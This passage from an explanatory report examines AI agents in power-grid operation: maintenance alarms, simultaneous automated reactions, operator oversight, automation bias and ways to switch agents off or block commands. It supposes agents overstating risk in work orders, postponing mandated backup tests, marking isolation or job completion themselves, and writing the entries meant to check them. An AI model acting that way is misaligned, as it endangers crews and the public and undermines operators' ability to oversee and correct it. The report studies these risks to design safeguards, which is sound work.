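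The 0.125 Hz setting in Britain would have passed such a comparison because it complied with the rules in force when the generators connected. Finding the danger required studying how much generation would disconnect at once, and neither ESO nor the local network companies monitored small generators' output in real time. In Chile, the CEN could not judge many relay operations because companies had not supplied the necessary records. An agent could have listed the missing data, as long as it didn't invent values to fill the gaps.

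### Predictive maintenance, from sensor to work order

Predictive maintenance means repairing equipment when data suggest it will fail soon, instead of at fixed intervals. For a large transformer, the data might include load, oil temperature and the gases dissolved in the oil. Overheating and electrical discharges break the oil down into gases such as hydrogen and acetylene, so rising gas levels can be an early warning.

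A machine-learning model turns these readings into a risk estimate, such as a 12% chance of failure within a year. If the utility's threshold is 10%, the software raises an alarm. An engineer then looks for the cause, usually starting with a repeat reading or an oil sample. If the problem is real, a planner creates a work order with the task, the parts, the crew and a date, and asks the grid operator for an outage.

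LLM agents are best suited to diagnosing faults and writing work orders, which involve manuals, past reports and calendars. But they can also make an uncertain estimate sound certain. If the model gives a transformer a 12% risk of failing within the year and an agent writes "failing transformer, replace urgently", the planner may never learn that the transformer would probably have lasted the year.

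*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, includes a hypothetical example of a company considering AI for an industrial generator. The company wants to detect failures 30 days in advance. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. It also requires that false alarms be rare, that every alarm include enough context for staff to act on, and that the data stay within a limit on network capacity.

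These are sensible things to measure, but the only risk the example lists is replacing equipment too early. It calls for "reliable" detection but sets no limit on how many failures the AI may miss. A system that postponed maintenance could meet the targets for downtime and cost in its first year, and the failures might come later. The example would be safer with a limit on missed failures and a trial long enough to count them.

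Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to learn how often a system misses faults and how its number of false alarms compares with its number of real ones. The targets in the example are not field results, so they don't show how well any product performs on real generators.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a utility has 1,000 transformers and 10 of them will fail within a year. A model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others over the year. It therefore gives 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of 990 is 49.5). The share of alarms that are correct is:

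9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

This share is low because failures are rare. Catching all 10 failures would raise it only to about 17%. To make half of the alarms correct, the utility would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%. It could also start with its oldest transformers. If 5% of those fail each year, about 49% of the same model's alarms for them would be correct.

An accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. A model that never raised an alarm would be correct for 990 of the 1,000 transformers, making it 99% accurate, but it would miss every failure. False alarms also add up over repeated checks. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of healthy transformers at every weekly check, and each check were independent, about 93% of them would get at least one false alarm within a year.

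### Missed failures and needless outages

A model that is wrong 85% of the time when it raises an alarm can still be worth having. Suppose an unexpected failure costs $3 million, a planned replacement costs $1 million and a short outage to investigate an alarm costs $50,000. These are invented figures, but they show how much the response to an alarm matters:

| Policy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| No model: 10 unexpected failures | $30 million |
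| Investigate each alarm, then replace the 9 failing transformers | about $15 million |
| Replace a transformer after every alarm | about $62 million |

The second and third policies both include $3 million for the failure that the model misses. Nine early replacements save $18 million and there are about 59 alarms to check, so with these figures, investigating an alarm is worthwhile if it costs less than about $300,000. An agent that ordered a replacement after every alarm, without investigating first, would lose money using the same model.

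The calculation leaves out some important effects. A transformer that fails unexpectedly can catch fire or injure someone, and the wait for a replacement can be long. A needless outage can also leave the grid without N-1 security. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors.

### Model drift

A model can become less accurate when its input data no longer resemble its training data, a problem engineers call model drift. This could happen if a new data centre keeps a transformer heavily loaded all night, or if a utility switches to a different brand of gas sensor.

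Drift that adds false alarms is easy to notice. If the false-alarm rate doubles to 10%, staff get about 108 alarms instead of 59, and only 8% are correct. Drift that causes missed failures is much harder to notice. If the model starts catching 60% of failures instead of 90%, the number of alarms falls only from about 59 to 56.

The utility would then have to detect the change from the few failures that occur. Even a model that still catches 90% of failures has about a 26% chance of missing two or more out of ten. Successful maintenance makes checking even harder, because nobody can be sure that a repaired transformer would otherwise have failed. Engineers can examine the parts they remove and record whether they found real damage. Without that step, a model that learns from its own alarms may count every repair as a correct prediction.

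CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend monitoring a maintenance model's outputs for unusual values. This should catch a sudden jump in predicted downtime, but may not show that the model has gradually stopped detecting one kind of fault.

### Maintenance that an agent wrongly postpones

In the example with 1,000 transformers, about 941 have no alarm, and only about one of those will fail within the year. Their risk is roughly a tenth of the average, so it can be reasonable to postpone some work on them. This reasoning applies only to faults that the sensors can detect, and gas readings do not reveal a worn breaker or a flat battery in the same substation.

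Backup equipment is especially easy to misjudge because it sits idle most of the time. In the 2025 blackout, the Chilean transmission company Transelec lost SCADA, remote control and voice communications, which slowed the restart across much of the country. An audit by the consultancy Quanta Technology found that the required tests would have revealed possible weaknesses in the control building's power supply, according to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*. El Mostrador reports that the regulator fined Transelec and Alfa Transmisora for inadequately maintaining SCADA backup equipment.

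An agent looking for savings might postpone tests of backup supplies, relays and black-start units because the equipment has had no recent failures or alarms. The delay would cause no trouble until the next blackout. Utilities should therefore keep fixed dates for these tests, whatever a model predicts.

### Several outages at once

Planning work orders one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose two transformers supply a town and either can carry the full load. A software update makes their gas sensors read too high, so the AI model monitoring them flags both. A scheduling agent books them for the same week because the crew will already be on site. Each outage passes its own study because the network model shows the other transformer in service, but the two outages together would black out the town.

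The operator's outage review should catch such an obvious case. Combinations of equipment in different places are less obvious, and fifty flagged transformers make 1,225 possible pairs. An agent can help by studying these combinations, but it has to include every outage the operator has already approved and repeat the studies when a job overruns. Many alarms on the same day are also a reason to check the sensors and software before taking anything out of service.

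### Danger to crews

Before people work on high-voltage equipment, someone has to isolate it, which means disconnecting it from every source of power. An agent that changes "to be isolated at 09:00" into "isolated at 09:00" could send a crew to a live line. It could also name the wrong circuit on a double-circuit line, or overlook a customer's generator that can feed power back into the line.

Crews normally test for voltage and connect the equipment to earth before touching it, so a wrong work order alone should not kill someone. But a crew in a hurry may skip a step, especially if the software has always been right before. A dispatcher may also switch a line back on while people are still working if an agent marks the job as complete because its scheduled time has passed. Only the person responsible for the isolation on site should be able to declare equipment safe to work on or ready to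 return to service. An agent can remind that person or point out a missing form, but it should not be able to fill in the confirmation.

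## What happens when many automated systems react at the same time?

Automated systems that are each safe alone can destabilise a grid when they react together. They may all correct the same error without allowing for each other, or act on outdated data. Governors on many generators can safely respond to the same fall in frequency because engineers decide in advance how much each one contributes. Companies that install AI agents separately may never agree on such limits. The evidence so far comes from calculations, simulations and simpler automation, including data centres that disconnected from the American grid together in July 2026.

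### Ten agents and one shortfall

A grid is 100 MW short of power. Each agent reads the same figure and, without knowing about the others, raises its output by 25% of the shortfall. Four agents add exactly 100 MW and remove the shortfall, but ten add 250 MW and create a surplus of 150 MW. In the next round, all ten cut their output by 25% of the surplus, which removes 375 MW in total and leaves the grid 225 MW short.

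If g is the agents' total response as a share of the error, each round follows the same rule:

next error = (1 − g) × present error

The error shrinks only if g is between 0 and 2.

| Agents | g | Error after each round, starting from 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50, 25, 12.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −50, 25, −12.5 |
| 8 | 2 | −100, 100, −100 |
| 10 | 2.5 | −150, 225, −337.5 |

The individual agents are identical in every row. A utility could test one of them, or even six together, and find nothing seriously wrong. On a real grid, the swings would stop growing once the agents ran out of capacity or relays started disconnecting equipment.

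Delay makes this worse. If the agents act on the previous round's measurement, the error shrinks only if g is between 0 and 1. Four agents removed the shortfall in one step with current data, but with this delay the error would cycle indefinitely through 100, 100, 0, −100, −100 and 0 MW.

### 100,000 home batteries

Timing matters even when nobody is trying to correct an error. For example, 100,000 home batteries might run the same software, which charges them at 5 kW when power is cheap and discharges them at 5 kW when it is expensive. When the price crosses the threshold, each battery changes its effect on the grid by 10 kW, for a combined swing of 1 GW.

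On the 50 Hz, 30 GVA grid from the inertia example, a 1 GW change initially moves the frequency at about 0.21 Hz per second. The frequency rises at this rate when the batteries start discharging and falls at the same rate when they all switch back to charging, as if a 1 GW power station had failed. About 145,000 such batteries would match the loss of Oskarshamn 3, the largest single loss that Nordic operators plan for. However, contingency lists normally include power stations and lines, not a software rule shared by many households.

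### Schedules and prices

Europe's grid already has a mild version of this problem. Power stations sell electricity in fixed blocks of time, so many of them change output within minutes of the hour, while demand changes gradually. This mismatch regularly makes the grid's frequency jump or dip around the hour. On 10 January 2019, just after 21:00, it fell to about 49.81 Hz across continental Europe. ENTSO-E traced the fall to the change of schedules combined with a frozen measurement on lines between Germany and Austria. Shorter trading blocks make each change in output smaller, but many power stations still change output at the same time.

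Prices can also make consumers react at the same time. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a market that passes wholesale prices directly to consumers. The operator doesn't know in advance how consumers will respond to a price. Their response changes demand, which changes the next price, and they respond again.

In this model, stability depends on how strongly consumers respond to price compared with producers. If a 1% price change moves demand by 0.3% and supply by 0.6%, the ratio is 0.5. A price that is 10% too high then makes demand 3% too low, which makes the next price 5% too low. The price after that is 2.5% too high, and the error dies away. If batteries triple consumers' response, the ratio rises to 1.5 and the price errors become 10%, −15% and 22.5%, the same pattern as with ten agents. Roozbehani and colleagues found that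 the system may become unstable once the ratio exceeds one.

The model leaves out line limits, generator limits and reserve shortages, so it can't be used to predict the point at which a particular grid would become unstable. It also describes prices and demand, not frequency. Roozbehani and colleagues say that suitable controls between the wholesale market and consumers could stabilise the system. Their warning that storage would make demand more responsive is more relevant now than in 2011, and an agent that checks the price every few minutes would add to the effect.

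### Companies that answer the same signal

Grid operators in the Netherlands and Belgium publish the grid's current imbalance almost in real time and invite many companies to react to it, according to *Agent-Based Analysis of the Impact of Near Real-Time Data and Smart Balancing* (2025), a simulation study. Companies responsible for keeping their own supply and demand on schedule can earn money by deviating from that schedule in the direction that reduces the imbalance.

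Doucet (2023) reports that, as a result, both countries need less of the reserve power that restores frequency. But if the companies overshoot, reserves in the opposite direction start ramping up while the original reserves are still ramping down, so for a time the two work against each other. The Dutch pricing rules are meant to prevent this by changing how the operator prices deviations in some periods.

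*Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025) tested the smallest possible case, with two companies that each choose whether to react and learn from the results. Even in this idealised setting, the companies settled into overreacting and reversing the imbalance in a significant fraction of the games, so learning from experience didn't reliably solve the problem. The two findings are compatible because a moderate total response reduces an imbalance, while an excessive one reverses it.

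The companies' goals can also conflict with the grid's needs. Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025), in *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*, point out that these companies try to maximise profit rather than minimise deviations from their schedules. Nguyen and colleagues propose a price that also depends on congestion, or lack of line capacity.

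AI agents with different goals could get stuck in a loop. Suppose one agent instructs a town's batteries to supply 20 MW to help balance the national grid, but the local transformer can carry only 15 MW. A second agent, which protects the transformer, cuts the batteries' output by 5 MW. The first agent detects a 5 MW shortfall and requests more. The batteries' output would keep rising and falling until someone gave one goal priority, even though both agents were working correctly.

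### What did RAND's simulations find?

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, studied what happens as more grid operators adopt AI. They adapted an existing game in which generators choose how much power to produce and aggregators choose how much demand to serve. Each player has its own costs or benefits, and all incur a penalty when supply and demand don't match. Performance is measured by total welfare, which combines the benefits, the costs and the penalty.

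In each round, the program picks one operator at random to choose again, unless a simulated communication failure has cut that operator off. The operator picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(T × u), where u is the option's payoff and T is how strongly the operator favours the best option, so bad choices are rare but possible.

Tapia and colleagues gave AI operators one of four advantages at a time: more options, more frequent turns, fewer communication failures or a higher T. They tested 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI operators of each kind, with 50 runs of 1,000 rounds per case. Only having more options caused trouble. AI operators with this advantage could choose any possible action, while the other operators could only choose actions close to their current one.

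With one or three AI operators of each kind, welfare rose close to its maximum of about zero, ending at an average of roughly −15,000 or −16,000 in the game's own units. With six or more of each kind, more runs slid towards a poor but stable state. In the replication of the original game, that state was at about −4.5 million, and no run that settled there recovered. An operator with many options could make one bad choice too large for the next operators to offset. The operators without AI steadied the system because they could make only small mistakes.

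This is weak evidence about AI on real grids. The "AI" in the game is a wider menu of options, with no language model or forecasting. In the original game every operator had that full menu, and the replication declined into the same poor state, so RAND's main addition was a group of cautious humans. Each run changed only one advantage, so the results also don't show whether AI operators with both many options and better judgement would avoid the decline.

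The operators also move one at a time, so the game doesn't test simultaneous reactions. It doesn't model overloaded lines or cascades, as Tapia and colleagues acknowledge. RAND's plain-language summary describes "thousands of simulations of a working power grid", which makes the work sound much closer to real operations than it is. The work still offers a modest but useful lesson, that a successful trial with a few AI operators may reveal little about what happens when most operators have AI.

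### Data centres that disconnected together

The best recorded example of automated systems reacting at the same time comes from Virginia, where ordinary protection and backup equipment disconnected data centres from the grid. That equipment follows fixed rules. Some data centres run AI models, but AI agents did not make the decisions to disconnect.

NERC's *Incident Review* describes the first large case, on 10 July 2024. A failed device caused a fault on a 230 kV line, and automatic equipment tried to put the line back into service three times from each end. This produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting at most 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid.

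Around 1,260 MW of the load disconnected at the third voltage dip, only 16 seconds after the first. Many data centres were set to switch to backup power if the voltage dipped three times within a minute, and to stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. This is sensible for one building, but the automatic attempts to restore the line kept causing dips, which triggered the switch at many data centres.

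A larger event followed on 22 July 2026 in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. A conductor came loose on another 230 kV line, and the line's protection worked correctly. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented a preliminary timeline together with the local utility, Dominion:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects automatically and disconnects again |
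| 07:56:25–07:56:30 | Two more attempts to reconnect it fail |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW of data-centre demand leaves the grid |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |

PJM says the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, which triggered the second. This resembles the cascade in Spain, except that customers disconnected instead of generators. In all, about 3,800 MW disconnected, almost 4% of PJM's demand. Wharton attributes the event to how the data centres respond to voltage disturbances. The timeline would fit a rule that counts voltage dips, though the preliminary findings don't establish that such a rule was involved.

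The frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The grid's large size helped a great deal. On the 30 GVA grid in the battery example, losing 3,800 MW of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.8 Hz per second.

POWER Magazine describes the event as thousands of small successes happening at once, because the computers kept running and the equipment operated as configured. An investigator could examine any one building and find that everything had worked, which is also why the event is relevant to AI agents.

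### NERC's alert

NERC had issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about such loads on 4 May 2026, eleven weeks before the July event. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) reports that it was only the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the alert was issued because large drops in demand and strong oscillations developed within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

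NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven actions for grid companies. They include collecting data centres' protection settings, testing new sites before they open, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication. Planners should also add the combined loss of several data centres to their contingency lists where such a loss is credible. Utilities could do the same for batteries or agents that share software.

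Grid companies had to report back by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for not taking the actions. One action is meant to stop routine faults from cutting off data centres, but it excludes reductions that customers start themselves, as they did in 2024. For those, NERC asks transmission owners to seek improvements with customers "where possible".

Missing information was a large part of the problem. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77% of the megawatts NERC evaluated (25,504 of 33,282) would behave in a disturbance. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied that guidance should reflect the technical limits of its members' equipment and not single out one industry.

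In November, PJM (2026) asked the federal regulator, FERC, to approve rules requiring computing sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected through routine disturbances. PJM says such rules would have reduced the effects of the July event, which is plausible because the fault itself was brief and routine. However, existing sites would have at least a year to comply.

### Random delays

A random delay spreads a simultaneous reaction over time. If each of the 100,000 batteries waits a random time of up to five minutes before switching, the 1 GW swing becomes a ramp of about 3.3 MW per second. Governors and automatic generation control can follow this ramp much more easily than a sudden jump.

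The delay works best if each agent takes a new measurement before acting. If the ten agents in the first example act one after another, each correcting 25% of the remaining shortfall, they reduce it to about 5.6 MW and never overshoot. If they wait but then act on the old figure, they still add 250 MW, but more slowly. Random delays are useless for a relay that has to clear a short circuit in milliseconds.

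### Ramp limits

A ramp limit caps how fast equipment may change its output or demand. NERC recommends agreeing ramp limits with data centres for when they reconnect to the grid, because 1,500 MW of demand returning at once could cause a new disturbance. PJM plans to develop ramp rules later.

Tapia and colleagues also tried limiting AI operators to small changes. All runs then settled at about −970,000, which avoided the worst state but was much worse than the results with a few unrestricted AI operators. Ramp limits have a similar drawback on a real grid, because they also slow down help in an emergency. They should therefore apply to batteries that follow prices but not to those that respond to a sudden fall in frequency. Equipment that ramps slowly may also still be changing its output after the error has gone, as happens with the opposing reserves that Doucet describes.

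### Coordination

Coordination is the most direct remedy for overcorrection because it sets the total response. If ten agents know there are ten of them, each can correct 10% of the error, and together they remove it. Automatic generation control already works roughly this way, with one program dividing the correction among power stations.

It depends on an accurate count of the agents. If ten more join and each of the twenty still corrects 10%, g doubles to 2 and the swings never die away. A central program can also send the same wrong command to every agent. A safer design would give each agent a small fixed share to keep to when communication fails, and the operator would approve a limit on the total before new agents join. Fresh data would also help. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) warns that without timely and reliable information,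 reactions to prices can cause overcorrections.

### Varied software

Using different software makes it less likely that one bug or threshold will trigger every device. But ten different programs that each correct 25% of a shortfall still overcorrect by 150% together. Variety also makes a grid harder to model, and modelling was already difficult with the data centres.

The 2024 event shows that systems with different designs can still share a weakness. The data centres used several types of backup power, including central batteries, rack-level batteries and flywheels. The rule about three dips in a minute could run on more than one of these designs, and it caused most of the loss. AI agents from ten vendors could have a similar weakness if they all used the same language model. They might all respond to the same storm warning by charging their batteries before the evening peak, just when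 the grid had the least power to spare.

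## Can human operators catch an agent's mistake in time?

Human operators can often catch an AI agent's mistake if they see the proposed action before it is sent and have several minutes to check it. Once the command has gone out, they may have only seconds. Even with enough time, they may miss a mistake because people tend to accept advice from software that is usually right. The best measurements of this tendency come from students and doctors, not grid operators.

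### How much time is there?

An operator has to notice a problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. All of this took roughly ten minutes per problem when Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested an AI adviser in PNNL's simulated control room. Many disturbances allow far less:

| Situation | Time available | Can a person decide? |
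|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | A fraction of a second | No |
| Loss of 1 GW on the grid in the inertia example | About 5 seconds to 49 Hz | No |
| Final voltage rise in Spain, 2025 | 38 seconds | No |
| Chile's northern island, 2025 | About 4 minutes | Perhaps, with a rehearsed response |
| Recovery after a large loss in North America | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Line failures in Ohio, 2003 | About an hour | Yes, if operators know about them |
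| Overload forecast for tomorrow | Hours | Yes |

These times apply to reacting to a disturbance. Reviewing an action beforehand is often much easier because the action can be delayed. Opening a line for maintenance could start a cascade within seconds, but a dispatcher can spend half an hour checking the request first. Changes to outage schedules and relay settings can also wait for review. Actions to relieve an overload are harder to review because the line keeps heating up in the meantime.

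An agent can also issue too many commands for operators to approve each one. An agent that adjusted 50 large batteries every five minutes would send 600 commands an hour. If each check took one minute, approving them would take ten people working full-time. A dispatcher could instead approve limits in advance, such as each battery's maximum output, how fast that output may change, and when the agent must stop.

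Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and a large part of Germany's. The operators have plenty of time a day ahead, when forecasts are uncertain, but have to hurry close to real time, when they know what the problem is. For a sudden outage, Koster and colleagues propose that the operator restrict the AI to one region and a search of under five minutes, then choose from the results. They didn't measure whether operators would catch a bad result.

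### The blackout of 14 August 2003

About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in 2003 after control-room staff in Ohio failed to notice that their grid was in trouble. They had about an hour from the first major line failure until the cascade became uncontrollable. The joint US–Canadian inquiry traced much of the delay to two software problems.

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, stopped working without alerting the operators. Meanwhile, the state estimator at MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, was not producing usable results. A MISO analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix a data problem and had forgotten to turn them back on. After colleagues noticed, there was another mismatch because the network model was missing a line outage.

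| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving reliable results |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 15:05 | A 345 kV line carrying 44% of its limit touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second 345 kV line disconnects, at 88% of its limit |
| 15:41 | A third disconnects, at 93% |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator recognises that the alarms aren't working |
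| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is fully working again |
| 16:06 | Another 345 kV line disconnects, and the cascade spreads out of control |

FirstEnergy's operators went almost an hour and a half without knowing that their alarms had failed. Neighbouring companies and a power station phoned to report problems, but the operators did not take these calls seriously enough because their own screens looked normal.

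If the operators had known about the first line failure, they would have had about 40 minutes to check N-1 security, shift generation and prepare to disconnect customers. By 15:46, according to the inquiry, only cutting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late, but nobody did it. *Naturalistic Decision Making For Power System Operators* notes that investigators of large outages often blame "Trees, Training and Tools", and this blackout involved all three.

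An agent that summarised alarms could fail in the same way, because an empty summary looks the same whether the grid is calm or the agent has stopped. The display should show when the agent last processed fresh data, and a separate program should raise an alarm if the agent stops.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without properly weighing other information. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied it with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. The students had to find the cause of each fault and order the right repair. Fourteen worked alone, and the others had an automated assistant that suggested a diagnosis. Some versions also recommended actions, or carried them out once the student confirmed.

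After 18 correct diagnoses, the assistant gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an assistant, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had warned them that the assistant could be wrong and told them to check. Of the 14 students working alone, 13 found the right cause.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but they either hadn't taken in the information or had trusted the assistant anyway. A log showing that a dispatcher opened all the right screens is therefore poor evidence that the dispatcher checked an agent's work.

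The assistant still helped overall. When it was right, students ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with 91% for those working alone. On these figures, students with an assistant would make fewer mistakes than those without one as long as the assistant was wrong less than about 21% of the time (9% divided by 43%). But they would catch only 57% of its errors. In the earlier estimate for CAISO's outage requests, an agent deciding alone made about three serious errors a week, and reviewers who performed like these students would let through more than one of them.

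Dispatchers may well do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did their normal work than when online workers did unfamiliar tasks. But wrong advice can still mislead experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times (7%) and corrected a mistake after good advice 29 times. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it made the experts' errors larger.

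The 7% is not comparable with the students' 43%, because the 7% includes all the cases where the AI was right. The useful number for a control room is the share of wrong proposals that dispatchers approve.

### Trials with grid operators

GridOptions, one of the first AI tools used in a transmission control room, suggests ways for TenneT's operators to prevent overloads. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who used it. The operators averaged 90 out of 100 on 11 small tasks, and their trust in AI averaged a moderate 69. However, the tests included no poor advice, so they don't show whether the operators would catch it.

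The researchers also recorded three of the operators doing larger tasks. The operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open a drawing of the substation that shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew which actions they needed. That's reasonable for an expert, but a wrong breaker would be easiest to spot in that drawing.

The only participant in the PNNL trial, an experienced power engineer, trusted the AI too little rather than too much. He often disregarded its recommendations and performed about equally well with and without them. The AI identified places by number instead of by substation name, and its advice differed from normal operating practice. An operator who learns to ignore such advice may also ignore it when it is right.

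Better evidence may come from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control that runs until March 2027. The EU's summary of its progress to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* (CORDIS), describes 12 test scenarios and ways to measure operators' workload and trust, but gives no error rates. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes a plan to combine the project's software at RTE, the French transmission operator, in April 2026. One component is meant to predict when an AI agent will fail, which could alert operators to check more carefully.

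### Alarms, habits and lost skills

A major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms (Cassiadoro, Kincic et al., 2021, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*). An agent could help by grouping alarms that have the same cause. But if it put the most important alarm in the wrong group, the dispatcher might never see it, so the full list should stay available.

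Approving proposals can also become a habit. A 2021 PNNL presentation for NASPI, an industry group for precise grid measurement, warned that someone who pressed a button every two minutes for 90 minutes would certainly make mistakes from fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. A screen that lets a dispatcher approve with one click but requires a written reason for rejection will probably lead to too many approvals.

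A utility could measure how often dispatchers miss an agent's mistakes by occasionally showing them proposals known to be wrong, with the command disconnected, and counting how many they approve. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays. Testing dispatchers this way would also give them experience of the agent being wrong. In experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, people who had never seen the assistant fail were less likely to check its diagnoses.

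Dispatchers may also lose the knowledge they need to spot an error. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, a study of 48 volunteers in a simulated chemical plant, those with AI support performed better overall but were less aware of what was happening in the plant. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students whose assistant had carried out the repairs became slightly worse at controlling the system by hand, while the other students with assistants improved. The first group's diagnoses didn't get worse, and they had used the assistant for only two hours, so this is weak evidence about the effect of using an agent for years. Grid staff already have a related problem, because some critical tasks are so rare that a person may never perform them in a career but must still be able to, as Cassiadoro and colleagues note.

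### What should an approval screen show?

A dispatcher needs enough information to disagree with the agent. In the earlier example of a line carrying 440 MW against a limit of 400 MW, the screen might show this for the cheaper option:

| Item | What the dispatcher sees | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Open breaker 12 at Northfield, on the line to Easton | Wrong breaker or wrong line |
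| Predicted effect | Flow falls to 350 MW, but losing transformer 2 would then overload another line | Loss of N-1 security |
| Data | Line flow from SCADA, 4 seconds old; transformer flow estimated, 11 minutes old | Old or invented data |
| Alternatives | Shift 100 MW between two power stations, which brings the flow to 390 MW; wait | A safer option that the agent ranked lower |
| How to undo it | Reclose breaker 12 after checking voltage on both sides | An action that is hard to reverse |

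The predicted effect should come from a power-flow solver, and the data's age and source should come directly from SCADA or the EMS. If the agent writes these entries, it can repeat its mistake on the screen meant to reveal it. Operators can't detect an error in the underlying records, such as a wrong transformer ratio, from the display alone. Someone has to compare the records with the equipment.

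The agent's steps should also be available for later checks. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) lists traceability, human oversight and role-based access rights among the requirements for agents that carry out grid studies. But a dispatcher with three minutes can't read a long log, so the approval screen has to be short. There is little research on how to design one. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) describe a similar gap in nuclear control rooms, where AI diagnosis has advanced faster than work on how to present it.

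### Approve each action, or set limits in advance?

CAISO and EPRI leave the decisions to people, and Khuhro reports that the AI's answers in their deployments can be traced and explained. Human approval suits outage review and planning well because there is time to check, and the reviewer may know something that isn't in the data, such as that a crew is running late.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) argues that some events leave no time for approval. For example, software may have to isolate a substation under cyberattack within milliseconds, while approval takes minutes or longer. The paper proposes that people set the software's limits when they design the system, define when it must refer a decision to a person, and audit its actions afterwards. Ordinary grid operation can also require fast action. National Grid reports that in a London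 trial in December 2025, software cut the electricity demand of a group of AI processors by more than a third in under a minute. A dispatcher could hardly review each cut that quickly, but could agree in advance how far and how fast demand may fall.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Yazdinejad and colleagues acknowledge that today's defensive systems normally can't change relay logic or switch physical equipment without human authorisation. Their argument for speed only weakly supports letting an LLM agent act without human approval. Relays and governors already handle the first seconds of a disturbance, and when an agent has several minutes to plan, a person can usually take a few minutes to check the plan.

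The difficult cases are actions needed within seconds or a few minutes. For these, an agent could prepare responses hours ahead, a dispatcher could approve them, and simple automation could trigger the right one. This would let the dispatcher check the responses without time pressure, but they would need rechecking whenever the grid changed significantly. The limits also need automatic barriers to enforce them, which the next section covers.

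### Switching the agent off

Switching off an agent stops new commands, but it doesn't undo earlier ones or replace the work the agent was doing. Suppose an agent has batteries supplying 200 MW during the evening peak. If switching off the agent also stops the batteries, the grid loses 200 MW at once, much as if a power station had failed. It would be safer for the batteries to hold their output briefly while automatic generation control takes over, or to ramp down slowly while dispatchers bring other generation online.

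Utilities need a fallback for advisory agents too. If a utility moved its outage reviewers to other jobs, it could still switch the agent off, but nobody would be left to review outage requests.

Cassiadoro and colleagues say that control-room staff must be able to take manual control when a tool fails. A written procedure is not enough, so the utility should also run busy shifts without the agent and time the handover. If staff need 20 minutes to take over but the batteries can safely hold their setpoints for only 10, the utility needs a simpler automatic mode to cover the gap.

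The fallback also has to avoid failing for the same reason as the agent. In 2003, when the main server for FirstEnergy's control-room software failed, the backup server took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, but the alarms still didn't work, and the technicians didn't check them with the operators.

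## How can a dangerous command be stopped before it reaches equipment?

A utility needs more than one barrier between an AI agent and the equipment it might control, because each barrier misses some dangerous commands. A physical check, in which ordinary software calculates a command's effect on the grid before releasing it, is the most effective barrier against commands that are permitted but harmful. Its main weakness is that it relies on the utility's own records, which may be wrong.

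| Barrier | Example of what it stops | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
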